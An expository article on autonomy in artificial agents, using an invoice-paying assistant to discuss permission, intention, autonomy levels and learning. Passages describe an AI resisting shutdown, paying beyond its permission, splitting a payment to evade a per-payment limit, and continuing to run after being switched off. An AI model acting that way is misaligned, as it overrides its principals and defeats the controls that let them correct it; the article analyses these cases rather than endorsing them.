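# Autonomy in artificial agents: permission to act and learning from action

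## Ability, intention and permission

Autonomy in artificial agents concerns how far, and in what sense, a computer system or robot acts for itself. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers use the word differently, so the same machine can count as highly autonomous to one of them and not autonomous at all to another. Their disagreements are easier to follow if we distinguish between what an agent can do, what it plans to do, and what somebody has allowed it to do.

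Suppose a company gives a software assistant access to its payment account. The assistant finds an overdue supplier invoice in the company's mail and plans to pay it. Whether it has permission to do so depends on facts not given here.

The assistant is an agent, a system that perceives its surroundings (here a mailbox and an account balance) and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. The company is its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Philosophers often require more of an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* sets out the standard theory, on which an agent acts when its own desires, beliefs and intentions cause its movements in the right way. Whether software has such states is disputed, but one can work out what the assistant is permitted to do without settling that question.

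Ability means having the means and the opportunity to bring something about. The assistant's means are its login and a working payment function. Its opportunity is an unpaid invoice and enough money in the account. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, whose lectures of 1959 and 1960 supply much of the vocabulary here, discusses both conditions in the Gifford Lectures' *Act and Ability*. Nobody can open a window that is already open, and likewise the assistant cannot pay an invoice that a colleague paid yesterday. Von Wright also distinguishes ability from a single success. Someone who fumbles a complicated lock open has succeeded once, but he can open such locks only if he normally succeeds when he tries. A person who has the ability may still fail on a given day.

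An intention is a plan that the agent has settled on and that guides its actions. A software agent's intentions have to be inferred from its behaviour, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test for this. An agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to produce the outcome. For example, if doing nothing would have been just as good for the assistant had the supplier's bill been settled anyway, the assistant intended to settle the bill. If the assistant would still pay even when the account balance was going to fall by the same amount whatever it did, the falling balance was a side effect. The test also covers intermediate steps. In one of the paper's examples, a robot sent for coffee resists being switched off on the way, and the resistance counts as intended because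 the robot needs it to get the coffee.

The proof that behaviour reveals the agent's own reasons holds only for an agent that is robustly optimal, meaning that it still chooses the best action when circumstances change, which no real assistant always does. Ward and colleagues also define only the intention behind an act and leave aside intentions for the future. If a payment has not yet gone out, the evidence of the assistant's intention is whatever it has done towards making the payment, such as filling in the supplier's account number.

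Unlike ability and intention, permission usually comes from somebody else. In the Gifford Lectures' *The Analysis of Norms*, von Wright splits any command, permission or prohibition into six parts, all of which appear in the example "the assistant may pay invoices under $500". The character is "may", as opposed to "ought" or "must not". The content is paying, and the condition of application is that an invoice under $500 is unpaid. The authority is the finance manager who said it, the subject is the assistant, and the occasion is any time until further notice. The content, condition and occasion make up what people usually call the scope of a permission: the actions, resources and circumstances it covers.

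### Where the three come apart

| Able to pay | Intends to pay | Has permission | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The assistant pays, and nobody has grounds to object |
| Yes | Yes | No | The assistant pays, and oversteps |
| Yes | No | Yes | The invoice stays unpaid, and the assistant has broken no rule |
| No | Yes | Yes | The assistant tries and fails, or never gets as far as trying |

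If the assistant can pay and intends to, but has no permission, the payment will normally still go through. The lack of permission prevents the payment only if somebody removes the assistant's ability to pay, for instance with a spending limit at the bank, or if the assistant is the kind of agent that drops a plan when it finds that it lacks permission. Most of the practical difficulty with artificial agents lies in this row of the table.

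An assistant that is able and permitted to pay an invoice but doesn't intend to does nothing wrong, because a permission is not an order. *Norms Language and Truth*, from the Gifford Lectures, illustrates this with a pedestrian light that reads "Cross now". The phrase is grammatically a command, but a pedestrian who stays on the kerb disobeys nobody. Von Wright calls leaving undone what one can do "forbearing". An assistant that never noticed the invoice forbears in the weakest sense, while one that noticed it and chose to wait until the end of the month forbears in a stronger sense. From the outside, both look the same as an assistant that believes it has no permission, so an unpaid invoice is poor evidence of whether the assistant overlooked it, chose to wait, or thought it wasn't allowed to pay.

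The last row raises the question of whether anyone can have permission to do what they cannot do. *Norms and Existence*, from von Wright's Gifford Lectures, extends Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can" to permissions, so that "may" also implies "can". Here "can" means general ability, not success on a particular occasion. If the bank's server is down, the assistant still has permission to pay but fails to use it. If the company never connected the assistant to a payment function, then on this view the manager's "you may pay" has not created a permission. That sounds odd, since the manager said it and meant it. Von Wright considers resolving this by separating giving a permission from having it. The manager can give it in March, and the assistant has it from May, when the technicians connect the account. He treats the principle as a decision about how to shape the concept of a norm,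 to be judged by how useful it is. For software that acquires its abilities after its instructions, the distinction between giving and having seems more useful than the principle alone.

### Weak and strong permission

Deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission, began with a very simple definition. Hansen and van der Torre (2008), in *Multiagent Games with Permissive Norms*, trace it to von Wright's founding paper of 1951:

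P p = ¬O¬p

Here O p means that p ought to be done, P p means that p may be done, and ¬ means "not". If p is "the assistant pays the invoice", the formula means that the assistant may pay exactly when it is not obliged to refrain from paying. The formula is modelled on the relation between possibility and necessity, since a thing is possible exactly when its opposite is not necessary.

By the time of the lectures, von Wright had come to think that there is more to permission than this. Nobody can list every kind of act, he argues, because new kinds appear as skills and institutions change. For example, he remarks that no one could get drunk before people had discovered how to distil alcohol. Any lawgiver will therefore have never considered a great many acts. Calling these acts permitted in the same sense as those the lawgiver has considered and allowed confuses two different situations,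 so he distinguishes weak from strong permission. An act is weakly permitted if nothing forbids it. It is strongly permitted if the authority has also dealt with it and allowed it, either expressly or as a logical consequence of its other rules.

If nobody at the company has ever mentioned invoices, the assistant has weak permission to pay this one but no strong permission. Now suppose the finance manager tells it that it may pay invoices under $500. It then has both kinds of permission to pay a $300 invoice. By the formula, it also still has weak permission to pay a $2,000 invoice, because the manager did not prohibit larger payments. Almost any human employee would take "may" to mean "may only" and conclude that larger payments are forbidden. That is a sensible inference about what the manager meant, but it does not follow from what she said, so someone has to build the inference into the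 assistant or state the prohibition outright.

Weak permission can also mislead a machine that consults written policy. In *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) treat an act as weakly permitted when a program fails to derive a prohibition of it from the rules, which in their system differs from deriving that there is no prohibition. In their example, a park has two rules: vehicles must stay out, and vehicles in an emergency must go in. If both apply and nobody has ranked them, the program can derive neither obligation, so entering and staying out are both weakly permitted. Similarly, a company might have one rule to pay every overdue bill at once and another to pay nothing to a supplier in dispute. The assistant would then be weakly permitted both to pay that supplier's overdue bill and to withhold payment, but only because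 the company had not settled which rule takes priority.

An express permission often makes an exception to a general ban. Governatori and colleagues cite the Australian consumer credit act of 2009, which forbids people to engage in credit activities and then allows licence holders to do so. But even without an earlier ban, a permission can limit what lower authorities may later forbid. Hansen and van der Torre retell a story by the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin in which a king, Rex, appoints a minister who can make laws but cannot change the king's. If Rex has permitted hunting on Saturdays and the minister then bans hunting all week, the ban has no effect on Saturday. In the same way, if the head of finance has told the assistant that it may pay small invoices, a team leader further down cannot forbid it, but could have done so if the head of finance had said nothing.

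Strong permissions also vary in how much the manager promises. In von Wright's weakest grade, toleration, she promises not to interfere but promises nothing about anyone else. If she also forbids others to block the payment, the assistant has what he calls a right. If she orders the technicians to give it a working login, it has a claim. Only a claim helps with the case in the last row of the table, where the assistant is permitted to pay but unable to.

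Ross (1968), in *Directives and Norms*, disputed von Wright's refusal to define permission as the negation of obligation, and von Wright himself left open whether a more elaborate definition in terms of prohibitions might succeed. For the design of an agent, how permission is defined matters less than the practical difference between an act that someone considered and an act that no one thought of, and that difference exists whoever is right.

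### What silence means

Von Wright calls a set of rules open if it leaves some acts undecided. One can close it by adding a rule for those acts, usually that the code permits whatever it does not forbid. He insists that this rule is itself a very broad permission, which an authority may or may not have issued, rather than a consequence of what the word "permitted" means.

The opposite rule, that whatever the code does not permit is forbidden, can be impossible to follow if it is applied without restriction. If nobody has mentioned the invoice, nobody has permitted the assistant to pay it or to leave it unpaid. The rule would forbid both, but the assistant has to do one of them. Applying the rule only to acts avoids this problem. Any act that lacks permission is then forbidden, so leaving it undone is allowed. However, this makes inaction always blameless, even when late fees are piling up.

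An assistant that treats silence as permission will pay the $2,000 invoice, while one that treats silence as prohibition will not. The first will make mistakes by doing things nobody thought to forbid, and the second by failing to do useful things nobody thought to allow. Neither a list of prohibitions nor a list of permissions can be complete, for von Wright's reason, so the company must choose which kind of mistake it would rather risk. The two assistants also diverge over time. If an update lets the software open a line of credit, which no policy mentions, the first assistant is now permitted to do so without anyone having decided that it should be, while the second assistant's permissions stay the same. When an agent gains abilities faster than its principal can review them, this seems a strong reason to read silence as prohibition, at least for acts that are hard to undo.

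The rules can also leave open whether an action is permitted. The assistant then asks someone who has the authority to decide.

### Permission and authority

Authority is the standing to change what others, or the agent itself, are permitted or obliged to do. (Von Wright uses the word for the person who issues the rule.) The finance manager exercises authority when she tells the assistant what it may pay. The assistant also exercises some authority whenever it pays a bill, because the company then no longer owes the supplier that money.

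An agent can have this kind of standing without permission to use it. Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich, in *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, give an example from canon law, under which a man who has left the priesthood keeps his sacramental powers but may not use them. If he uses them anyway, the sacrament is still valid. Similarly, suppose the manager has expressly forbidden payments over $500, but the assistant's standing with the bank has no such limit, and it pays the $2,000. The payment can still bind the company and discharge the debt. The company has a complaint against the assistant, or against whoever set it up, but that complaint does not by itself recover the money. The law of agency determines exactly when an unauthorised act binds the principal.

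An agent can also have permission without authority. Many permitted acts, such as smoking, involve no authority, and a manager might let the assistant sign contracts even though the other party does not recognize its signature.

Computer systems tend to hide the distinction. Sileno and colleagues point out that access-control software, such as the commands that grant privileges to database users, generally treats permission to do something and the power to do it as a single setting. The assistant's access settings therefore show which actions it has the power to take, but they can easily allow more than it has permission to do. Suppose the bank does enforce a limit of $500 per payment, and the assistant settles the $2,000 invoice in five payments of $400. Each payment passes the check, but whether the permission covered them depends on what the manager meant by an invoice under $500, which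 no per-payment limit can express.

### Ensuring an outcome and leaving it possible

The permissions discussed so far concern acts that the assistant performs alone. A principal often cares about an outcome that also depends on other agents, and then even a clear permission can have two readings. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (Shi, 2024) starts with the example of a factory on a river. A second factory upstream may release up to 60 grams of a pollutant a day, and more than 100 grams in total kills the fish. If the new factory releases 20 grams, the fish live whatever the upstream factory releases, so the action *ensures* their survival. If it releases 60, they may live or die depending on the upstream factory, so the action only *admits* of their survival. If the city rules that the new factory may release any amount as long as the fish are not killed, the limit is 40 grams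 a day if the factory must ensure their survival, and 100 if its action need only admit of it.

The same ambiguity arises if the manager tells the assistant to pay whatever it likes so long as the account does not go overdrawn. Suppose the account holds $1,000 and a payroll program will draw an unknown sum of up to $600 the same day. A payment of $400 ensures that the account is not overdrawn, while a payment of $900 might or might not lead to an overdraft. The manager's instruction does not settle whether the $900 payment is permitted. An assistant that takes the looser reading, which permits any payment that might not lead to an overdraft, can comply every day and still overdraw the account.

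Shi crosses this distinction with another one. In some permissions *every* action that meets the description is allowed, as in the city's ruling. In others there is only *some* allowed action that meets it. If a contract obliges the factory to release at least 30 grams a day, it can still choose 35 and keep the fish safe. If the contract requires at least 50, no permitted amount ensures their survival, though some amounts admit of it. With D for the set of actions that agent *a* is permitted to take in its present situation, the four forms are:

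- strong permission to ensure p: every action of *a* that ensures p is in D
- strong permission to admit p: every action of *a* that admits of p is in D
- weak permission to ensure p: some action in D ensures p
- weak permission to admit p: some action in D admits of p

"Strong" and "weak" here mean "every" and "some", which is not how von Wright uses them. With one agent and no randomness, ensuring a result and admitting it are the same, so the four forms reduce to two. Shi proves that with several agents, or some randomness, none of the four can be defined in terms of the others, so a principal who has specified one has not settled the rest. The weak forms are worth checking before handing over any task because they combine permission with ability, and so show whether the agent has any permitted way to bring about the result. Shi also shows that a program can check them on a finite model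 in time proportional to the length of the statement and the size of the model.

### Three senses of autonomy

Calling the assistant autonomous could mean any of three things. Operational independence is how far an agent acts without human involvement, which engineers often divide into levels. An assistant that pays invoices overnight with nobody watching has a lot of it. Learned autonomy is how far an agent's behaviour comes from its own experience rather than its designer's knowledge, as when the assistant has learned from past payments which suppliers charge late fees. Self-government is choosing or revising one's own goals and the rules one accepts. The assistant would be doing this if it concluded that the $500 limit was a bad rule and stopped treating it as binding.

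## Autonomy as independence that others grant

If the company lets its assistant pay invoices overnight with nobody watching, the assistant gains operational independence, although its software has not changed. On one common view, an artificial agent's autonomy is this kind of independence. An agent is as autonomous as people let it be, so nobody could discover how autonomous it is by examining the agent alone.

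NASA's early Mars rovers could do more for themselves than NASA let them do, according to *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013). A large team of engineers directed the rovers in detail because a mistake would have been very costly. The paper distinguishes self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA held the rovers' self-directedness below their self-sufficiency, which the paper calls under-reliance. The opposite mistake, over-trust, is to give a machine more freedom than it can handle. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that only people decide what authority to delegate to a machine, and only people answer for the consequences.

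Since at least the 1970s, engineers have graded machines by how much they do without a person. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how this varies with the degree of automation. The operator could share a task with the computer, with both working on it at once, or trade the task, giving the computer complete control until the operator took it back. In one laboratory system of the time, the arm could unscrew a nut by itself, and the operator could take over at any time by pulling a control stick. Taking over did not change the arm's abilities. Sheridan's levels of automation became the model for many later scales.

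### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever made the request, whether a person or another agent. To show that autonomy is a design choice, they describe one agent at five levels, changing the user's role but not the agent's abilities. At each level the agent has the same model, the same computer, and the same tools for browsing, running code and writing documents. It also gets the same request, to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

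| Level | User's role | How the research goes | Control the user has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the work; the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request | Calls on the agent, or approves what it proposes, before it acts |
| 2 | Collaborator | They agree on a plan and divide it, with the agent reading reports while the user analyses data | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
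| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user which literature to explore further | Can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or reaches a step that requires approval | Approves or rejects, and can say in advance which steps need approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent writes the whole report and finds its own way round obstacles | Can read the activity log and switch the agent off |

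The same company could put its invoice assistant at any of these levels. At level 1, the finance manager would pick each invoice and tell the assistant to pay it. At level 4, the assistant would pay routine bills and ask her about the rest. At level 5, it would pay everything, and she could intervene only by shutting it down.

Feng and colleagues don't think a higher level makes a better agent. Level 1 suits work where mistakes have serious consequences or where the user wants to learn a skill. They doubt that level 5 is usually worth the risk, except in closed environments such as simulations, or with material so complex that a user's corrections would introduce errors. They also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends largely on an agent's tools. A program that can only use a calculator but runs unchecked in the background all day has less agency and more autonomy than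 an agent that has many tools but keeps asking for advice.

But a developer's decision doesn't fully settle what happens in use. At level 4, a busy user may start to approve requests without reading them. She is still nominally an approver but has in practice become an observer, although nobody decided to raise the agent's level. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem, and worry that a badly aligned agent could exploit it to win approval for riskier actions. So we have to find out at least part of an agent's operational independence by watching how people use it.

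Their proposals for measuring autonomy raise a similar difficulty. They suggest that an outside body should test agents and issue certificates, each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A change to any of these can invalidate the certificate. To find an agent's level, testers would first let it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If not, a helper becomes more involved in each round until the agent reaches that rate, and its level depends on how much help it needed.

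This is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy is a design decision. An invoice assistant that gets half its payments wrong unless somebody corrects it would receive a low level, even if the company lets it run unattended. The test mostly measures how much help an agent needs, which is closer to ability. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) explicitly defines autonomy that way, as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, and treats it as one of five measurable dimensions of being an agent. By this definition, a Mars rover is as autonomous when engineers direct its every move as when it drives itself. Either definition is workable, but a capacity score doesn't measure how much the company has allowed its assistant to do, or how much it should allow.

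### Allowed levels and capability levels

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) use separate scales for what a system can do (capability levels C1 to C5) and what an organisation authorises it to do (allowed levels A1 to A5). They compare this with office work, where an employee may be fully able to do a task and still need approval first.

| | Capability: what the system can do | Allowed level: what the system may do |
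|---|---|---|
| 1 | C1: recognise patterns or do simple reasoning when called, like a model that labels objects in an image | A1, "hands on": do one bounded task when a person calls it; that person corrects any error |
| 2 | C2: reason well enough to help people decide, as in forecasting that draws on business knowledge | A2, "instructions on": analyse and recommend, while people carry out every action |
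| 3 | C3: plan, use tools and complete a task that a person defines, such as analysing a dataset | A3, "eyes on": carry out multi-step work under supervision |
| 4 | C4: plan and complete open-ended work from a goal, such as building a market report | A4, "mind on": pursue a goal within fixed limits, with no approval of individual steps |
| 5 | C5: monitor, adapt and run whole operations independently, such as a supply chain | A5, "mind off": make and execute decisions within a policy that people set beforehand |

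The rows line up because capability limits permission. A C3 system can have A3 at most, a C4 system A4, and so on.

Reviewers first assess the system's capability, which sets the highest level it may be given. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether people can reverse the system's actions, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. If it isn't, they consider lower levels, down to A1. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the organisation should redesign the system before deploying it. Zheng and colleagues use their company's existing questionnaires to judge risk and tell readers to use their own, so two organisations could follow the same steps and arrive at different levels. The researchers expect most systems to end up between A1 and A3.

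In von Wright's terms, an allowed level is a strong permission.

### Two systems held below their capability

Zheng and colleagues apply the procedure to two systems at the oil company ExxonMobil. One finds and repairs gaps in a large data platform that takes in live sensor readings from drilling. When somebody requests a repair, a supervising agent has one agent look for gaps, another read job logs for the cause, and a third start a repair job. Each specialist agent is only at C3, but the reviewers rated the whole system at C4 because together the agents break a goal into steps and carry it out. It falls short of C5 because it doesn't continuously monitor itself or adapt.

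The company allows this system only A3. Some repairs are backfills, which reload missing data, and a bad backfill can corrupt other systems that depend on the data, lower the data's quality without anyone noticing, or waste computing resources. A person therefore approves consequential actions, watches the results and can step in. The company allowed even A3 because staff can check the output against the true data, each agent reasons in only three or four steps, and repairs are reversible. Zheng and colleagues think A2, in which the system recommends repairs and staff carry them out, would also have been reasonable.

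These reasons conflict slightly, because if repairs are reversible, it is less obvious why a person must approve them. Approval is probably still needed because nobody can reverse an error before noticing it, and by then other systems may have used the bad data.

The other system advises engineers who run oil and gas wells and have about 20,000 free-form field reports to review each year. It searches databases and operating procedures, reads engineering drawings and calculates what size equipment a well needs. The reviewers rated it C3. It plans and uses tools, but it follows an established workflow and sends each question to one specialist agent, whereas a C4 system would work out its own plan for an open-ended goal.

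Here the company allows only A2, so the system recommends and the engineers decide and act. Nobody has an independent record of the right answers to check its output against. Physical actions are largely irreversible, and once a crew has installed equipment of the wrong size down a well, nobody can undo the choice. Interpreting the reports also takes engineering judgement, much of it unwritten. Zheng and colleagues argue that under A2 a failure is a flawed recommendation that an engineer can catch.

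That argument is weaker than it looks, because a flawed recommendation is also harder to catch when there is nothing to check it against. The restriction guarantees that an engineer makes the final decision. Whether it prevents many bad decisions depends on how often engineers notice errors, and the paper has no figures on this.

All six authors work for ExxonMobil, which runs both systems. They compare no outcomes, and they give no error rates for either system or results from running one system at two allowed levels. They write that the deployments demonstrate the framework's effectiveness, but the deployments show only that the company's reviewers could use it to reach a decision. One aim is for different reviewers to reach consistent conclusions about similar systems, but they leave testing this to future work.

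### Whether capability should limit permission

Zheng and colleagues call capability an upper bound, but they also write that a less capable system may receive greater freedom within a tightly constrained scope. The two statements are compatible if "greater" means greater than that of some more capable system. For instance, a C3 system with one harmless task could have A3, while a C4 system in a riskier job has A2.

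However, a narrow scope can justify more freedom than the upper bound permits. Suppose the company's office rent is the same every month and a simple script pays it on the first. The script can't plan or reason, so it is at C1 at best, and under the framework somebody would have to start it by hand each month. There seems little point in that, since the script does its one task as reliably as any employee. Bradshaw and colleagues similarly observe that a thermostat is both self-sufficient and self-directed in its one job. Feng and colleagues also accept that an agent of modest ability can act autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks.

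The trouble comes from treating capability as an inherent property of the system. For a given permission, the company needs to know whether the agent can reliably do the permitted acts in the permitted circumstances. A general rating is a poor guide to this because it can overstate an agent's ability at a particular task as well as understate it, and even a C4 agent may be bad at some tasks. If reviewers assessed ability within the scope, the upper bound would make sense, since nobody should leave an agent alone with a task that it can't do reliably alone. But they would have to reassess it whenever the scope changed. Zheng and colleagues want to avoid this, and count it as an advantage that an organisation can change the allowed level without reassessing capability.

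They also count adaptation as a capability, though it appears only at C5, and suggest that organisations more interested in learning or self-improvement might add further capability levels. So if the invoice assistant began to learn from its past payments, it would become more capable, but no more autonomous until somebody raised its allowed level. Anyone who thinks learning from experience makes an agent autonomous would say its autonomy had already grown.

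### Reversibility belongs to the action

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) points out that an action's reversibility depends on what the tool does and how hard it is in practice to undo the result, whoever approved the action. If $2,000 has gone to the wrong supplier, getting it back is equally hard whether the assistant acted alone or the manager approved the payment. Zheng and colleagues write that reversibility decreases as the allowed level rises, which is misleading if it suggests that authorising an action changes how easily somebody can undo it. The examples in their own paper fit Safin and Balta's point better than this general statement. A coding agent's change to a repository that keeps earlier versions is reversible, and a control command to a chemical process is not. Raising the allowed level widens the range of irreversible actions that an agent may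 take without asking.

Safin and Balta therefore use two scales. They take the first from Feng and colleagues' five user roles. The second grades an agent's reach, from reasoning about text it is given, through reading outside sources, to changing outside records. Near the top of this scale, they separate changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records, from those that are hard to undo, such as payments. They argue that an agent that scans new legislation and posts summaries can run almost unsupervised because it can't alter any official record. As people get fewer chances to correct errors, an agent's reach has to stay within what it can handle reliably by itself.

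At A3, an action must have human approval, be reversible, or have its potential damage limited in some other way. Approval reduces the chance of a mistake, while reversibility reduces the harm from one, but a company that wants reversible payments has to change how it makes them. One way to do this is what Safin and Balta call write staging, in which the agent writes to a provisional record that takes effect only after a separate step commits it. For example, the assistant could put its payments in a queue that somebody releases the next morning. Until then, the manager could delete a wrong payment without losing any money.

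It isn't always clear which actions are reversible. In one of Safin and Balta's worked examples, an agent sorts a public body's incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible unit. They count the emails as reversible and note that the recipients can catch errors. But if a misdirected document contains personal information, forwarding it to the right unit doesn't undo the disclosure.

### One scale for many tasks

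A single level may be too crude to describe a whole agent. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by advisers to the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department abandon levels of autonomy. A military mission involves many functions, some of them simultaneous, and people may delegate one to the computer while they keep control of another, so a system can be at several levels at once. The division can also change between phases of the mission. The Board complained that levels focus attention on the machine rather than on how it works with its operator, and it blamed this for brittle designs that needed extra staff.

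Bradshaw and colleagues, who endorse the recommendation, add that the levels don't always have a clear order. Zheng and colleagues' scale seems to have this problem. At A1 an agent may carry out a small task when somebody calls it, but at A2 it may only recommend, so it is hard to say which level gives the agent more freedom.

Part of the Board's criticism is that planners misused levels. Sheridan's taxonomy gave engineers a vocabulary for how a person and a machine were interacting at a given time in a mission. Later planners treated it as a development roadmap in which each level was a harder technical milestone and a vehicle stayed at one level throughout. A company that uses a level to record what it has authorised isn't making that mistake. Graded levels also improved on earlier practice. According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999),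 engineers had traditionally given each task wholly to a person or wholly to a machine, and researchers discussed intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved and aware of what was happening.

Defenders of levels can also assign them task by task. Safin and Balta do this with the document-sorting agent, which sends a document without human help when its classifier's confidence is high and otherwise refers it to an expert. In their view, the agent moves between levels 5 and 4 from one document to the next.

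This answers the objection, but it makes the levels less useful. A full description of the invoice assistant's position might be that it pays recurring bills alone, asks about new suppliers and never touches payroll. A single level can at best summarize that list of permissions and their scopes. A summary may help a review board track many systems, but somebody who knows only that the data-repair system is at A3 can't tell whether it may start a particular backfill without asking.

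The criticism of scales does not challenge the underlying view that autonomy is independence that others grant. The Defense Science Board rejected levels of autonomy but still counted a capability as autonomous if people had delegated it to the machine.

### Freedom that others can withdraw

One might also object that freedom which somebody can withdraw at will isn't autonomy. The word comes from the Greek for self-governance, and a region doesn't govern itself if the capital can strike down its laws. A servant with an indulgent master may do as he pleases for years, but he still depends on the master's goodwill. Every agent on Feng and colleagues' scale is in the servant's position, since the user has an off-switch even at level 5. Bradshaw and colleagues report a stricter view, held by the computer scientist Michael Luck and his co-authors, that the defining feature of autonomy is an agent's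 ability to generate its own goals, which permission alone can't give it.

A defender can reply that by this standard hardly anyone with a job is autonomous at work. The Defense Science Board remarks that there are no fully autonomous soldiers, just as there are no fully autonomous systems. Yet a nurse who may adjust a dose herself differs from one who must call a doctor first, even if the hospital could change the rule tomorrow. Operational independence captures this difference, which is the one a company needs to know about when it decides how many people to put on the night shift.

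The comparison with people is limited. A soldier who loses all his discretion can still think an order wrong and refuse it, but an agent could have a great deal of operational independence without any comparable ability to assess its own rules. The objection therefore succeeds if autonomy means self-government, and people who use the word in the engineers' sense should not claim that removing an approval step grants self-government.

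The view that autonomy is only what others grant also faces a harder case. Suppose the assistant found a way to keep running after the manager had switched it off. It would be acting with less human involvement than before, but nobody would have allowed this. On a strict reading of the view, the assistant has overstepped its permission and its autonomy has not increased. That description is reasonable for deciding who is at fault. But the company would also want to know how far the assistant was in fact acting alone, and could not learn this from its record of what it had authorised.

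## Autonomy as learning from one's own actions

On a second common view, an agent is autonomous only to the extent that it has learned its behaviour for itself. The company's invoice assistant would be autonomous in this sense to the extent that it had worked out what to do from the results of earlier payments. It would not be autonomous if a programmer had foreseen every case and written down what to do. The number of payments that somebody has to approve would make no difference.

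Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the standard AI textbook, call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. Their example is a clock whose owner flies from California to Australia. An ordinary clock would still show Californian time. A manufacturer who knew about the trip in advance could build in a mechanism that set the clock to Australian time at the right moment, but the intelligence would then seem to belong to the manufacturer.

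An agent can respond to its surroundings and still lack this kind of autonomy. Russell and Norvig describe an agent that looks up each action in an enormous table, with an entry for every history of inputs it could receive. They say it has no autonomy because its designer worked out the best actions beforehand. A thermostat lacks this kind of autonomy for the same reason, although Bradshaw and colleagues count it as self-directed. In a later edition, quoted in a reader's notes on *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig write that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on its own percepts and learning processes.

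Russell and Norvig also want agents to learn for the practical reason that built-in behaviour fails when the assumptions behind it fail. A dung beetle lays its eggs and then fetches a ball of dung to plug the nest. If somebody takes the ball away on the way, the beetle carries on and makes the motions of plugging the nest without it. But an agent with no experience and no built-in knowledge could only act at random, so they say it needs some initial knowledge to get by while it learns, just as animals need reflexes.

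### How much of an estimate is the designer's

"To the extent that" makes autonomy a matter of degree, and in a simple case we can calculate the degree. As an illustration, suppose that the assistant emails a supplier whenever it finds an error in an invoice. Its designer expects the supplier to send a correction four times out of five, and gives this expectation the weight of 10 observations, 8 successes and 2 failures. The assistant's first estimate is therefore 8/10, or 0.80. It then sends 90 emails and receives 27 corrections, so its estimate becomes

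(8 + 27) / (10 + 90) = 0.35

This is a weighted average of the designer's figure and the assistant's own success rate of 27/90:

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.35

At the start, all the weight was on the designer's figure. After 90 trials, only 10% of it is.

The designer's share depends on the number of trials, not their results. If 72 of the 90 emails had worked, the estimate would still be 0.80 and the assistant would behave exactly as before, yet the designer's share would again be 10%. Measuring learned autonomy therefore requires asking whether an agent's behaviour would have changed if the results had been different, not just whether it did change.

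The designer also decides how easily experience can outweigh the initial guess. If the guess had carried the weight of 9,000 observations, the same 90 trials would have lowered the estimate only to about 0.795. The 10% figure also describes only this estimate. The designer still decided what counts as a success and chose to treat a reply from one supplier as evidence about the others.

### Owning the mechanism

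The roboticist Luc Steels drew a similar line between automatic and autonomous systems. According to Luck and d'Inverno's *Autonomy*, he held that an autonomous system must be automatic and also able to form and adapt its behaviour while it operates. Most robots are only automatic, because they remain under the control of their designers. This distinction helps separate the two views of autonomy, since operational independence is independence from whoever supervises the agent now, while learned autonomy is independence from whoever built it.

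*The Necessity of Learning for Agency* (Räz, 2016) argues on philosophical grounds that an agent's designer matters. Räz claims that an agent must control its actions, that this control requires the mechanism behind them to be its own, and that it can make the mechanism its own only by learning it. He tests the idea with projective simulation, a learning model that the physicist Hans Briegel helped develop. In this model, a percept starts a random walk through a network of memories, which ends in an action.

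In the simplest case, the model defends a wall. An attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and the model has to move the same way to block it. The model has no information about what the arrows mean. Each pairing of an arrow with a move has a weight h, which starts at 1, and the model picks a move with a probability equal to that move's share of the total weight for the arrow. After each round, every weight changes as follows:

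new h = h − γ(h − 1) + λ

Here λ is 1 for the pairing that has just blocked an attack and 0 for all others, and γ is the forgetting rate. Without forgetting, a pairing's first successful block raises its weight from 1 to 2 and the probability of repeating that move from 1/2 to 2/3.

After 250 rounds, the arrows reverse their meaning. Räz compares the learning model with three alternatives:

| Model | Before the reversal | After the reversal |
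|---|---|---|
| Hard-wired to follow the arrow | Blocks every attack | Blocks none |
| Moves at random | Blocks about half | Blocks about half |
| Programmed to switch moves after a failure | Blocks nearly every attack | Misses once for each arrow, then blocks every attack |
| Learns by projective simulation | Starts at about half and rises above 90% | Falls below 10%, then climbs back above 90% |

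In the learning model's first round, everything about its output comes from either its designers or a random number generator, so Räz does not count the output as an action. Later, its weights reflect what happened when it moved, rather than the designers' choices or chance. Räz concludes that the weights belong to the model and that its moves are actions in a very rudimentary sense.

The program that switches after a failure is the difficult case, because its behaviour also depends on its history and it performs better than the learner. Räz denies that it is an agent, because its designers fixed in advance how it responds to every history, whereas the learner's way of responding can itself change. But the learner's designers also fixed its update formula, which determines the odds of each move after any given history. Räz concedes that a constant learning rule is up to the designers. So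 there seems to be no sharp line between the two programs. They differ in how much their designers had to know about the game, since only the switching program required them to anticipate that the arrows might reverse.

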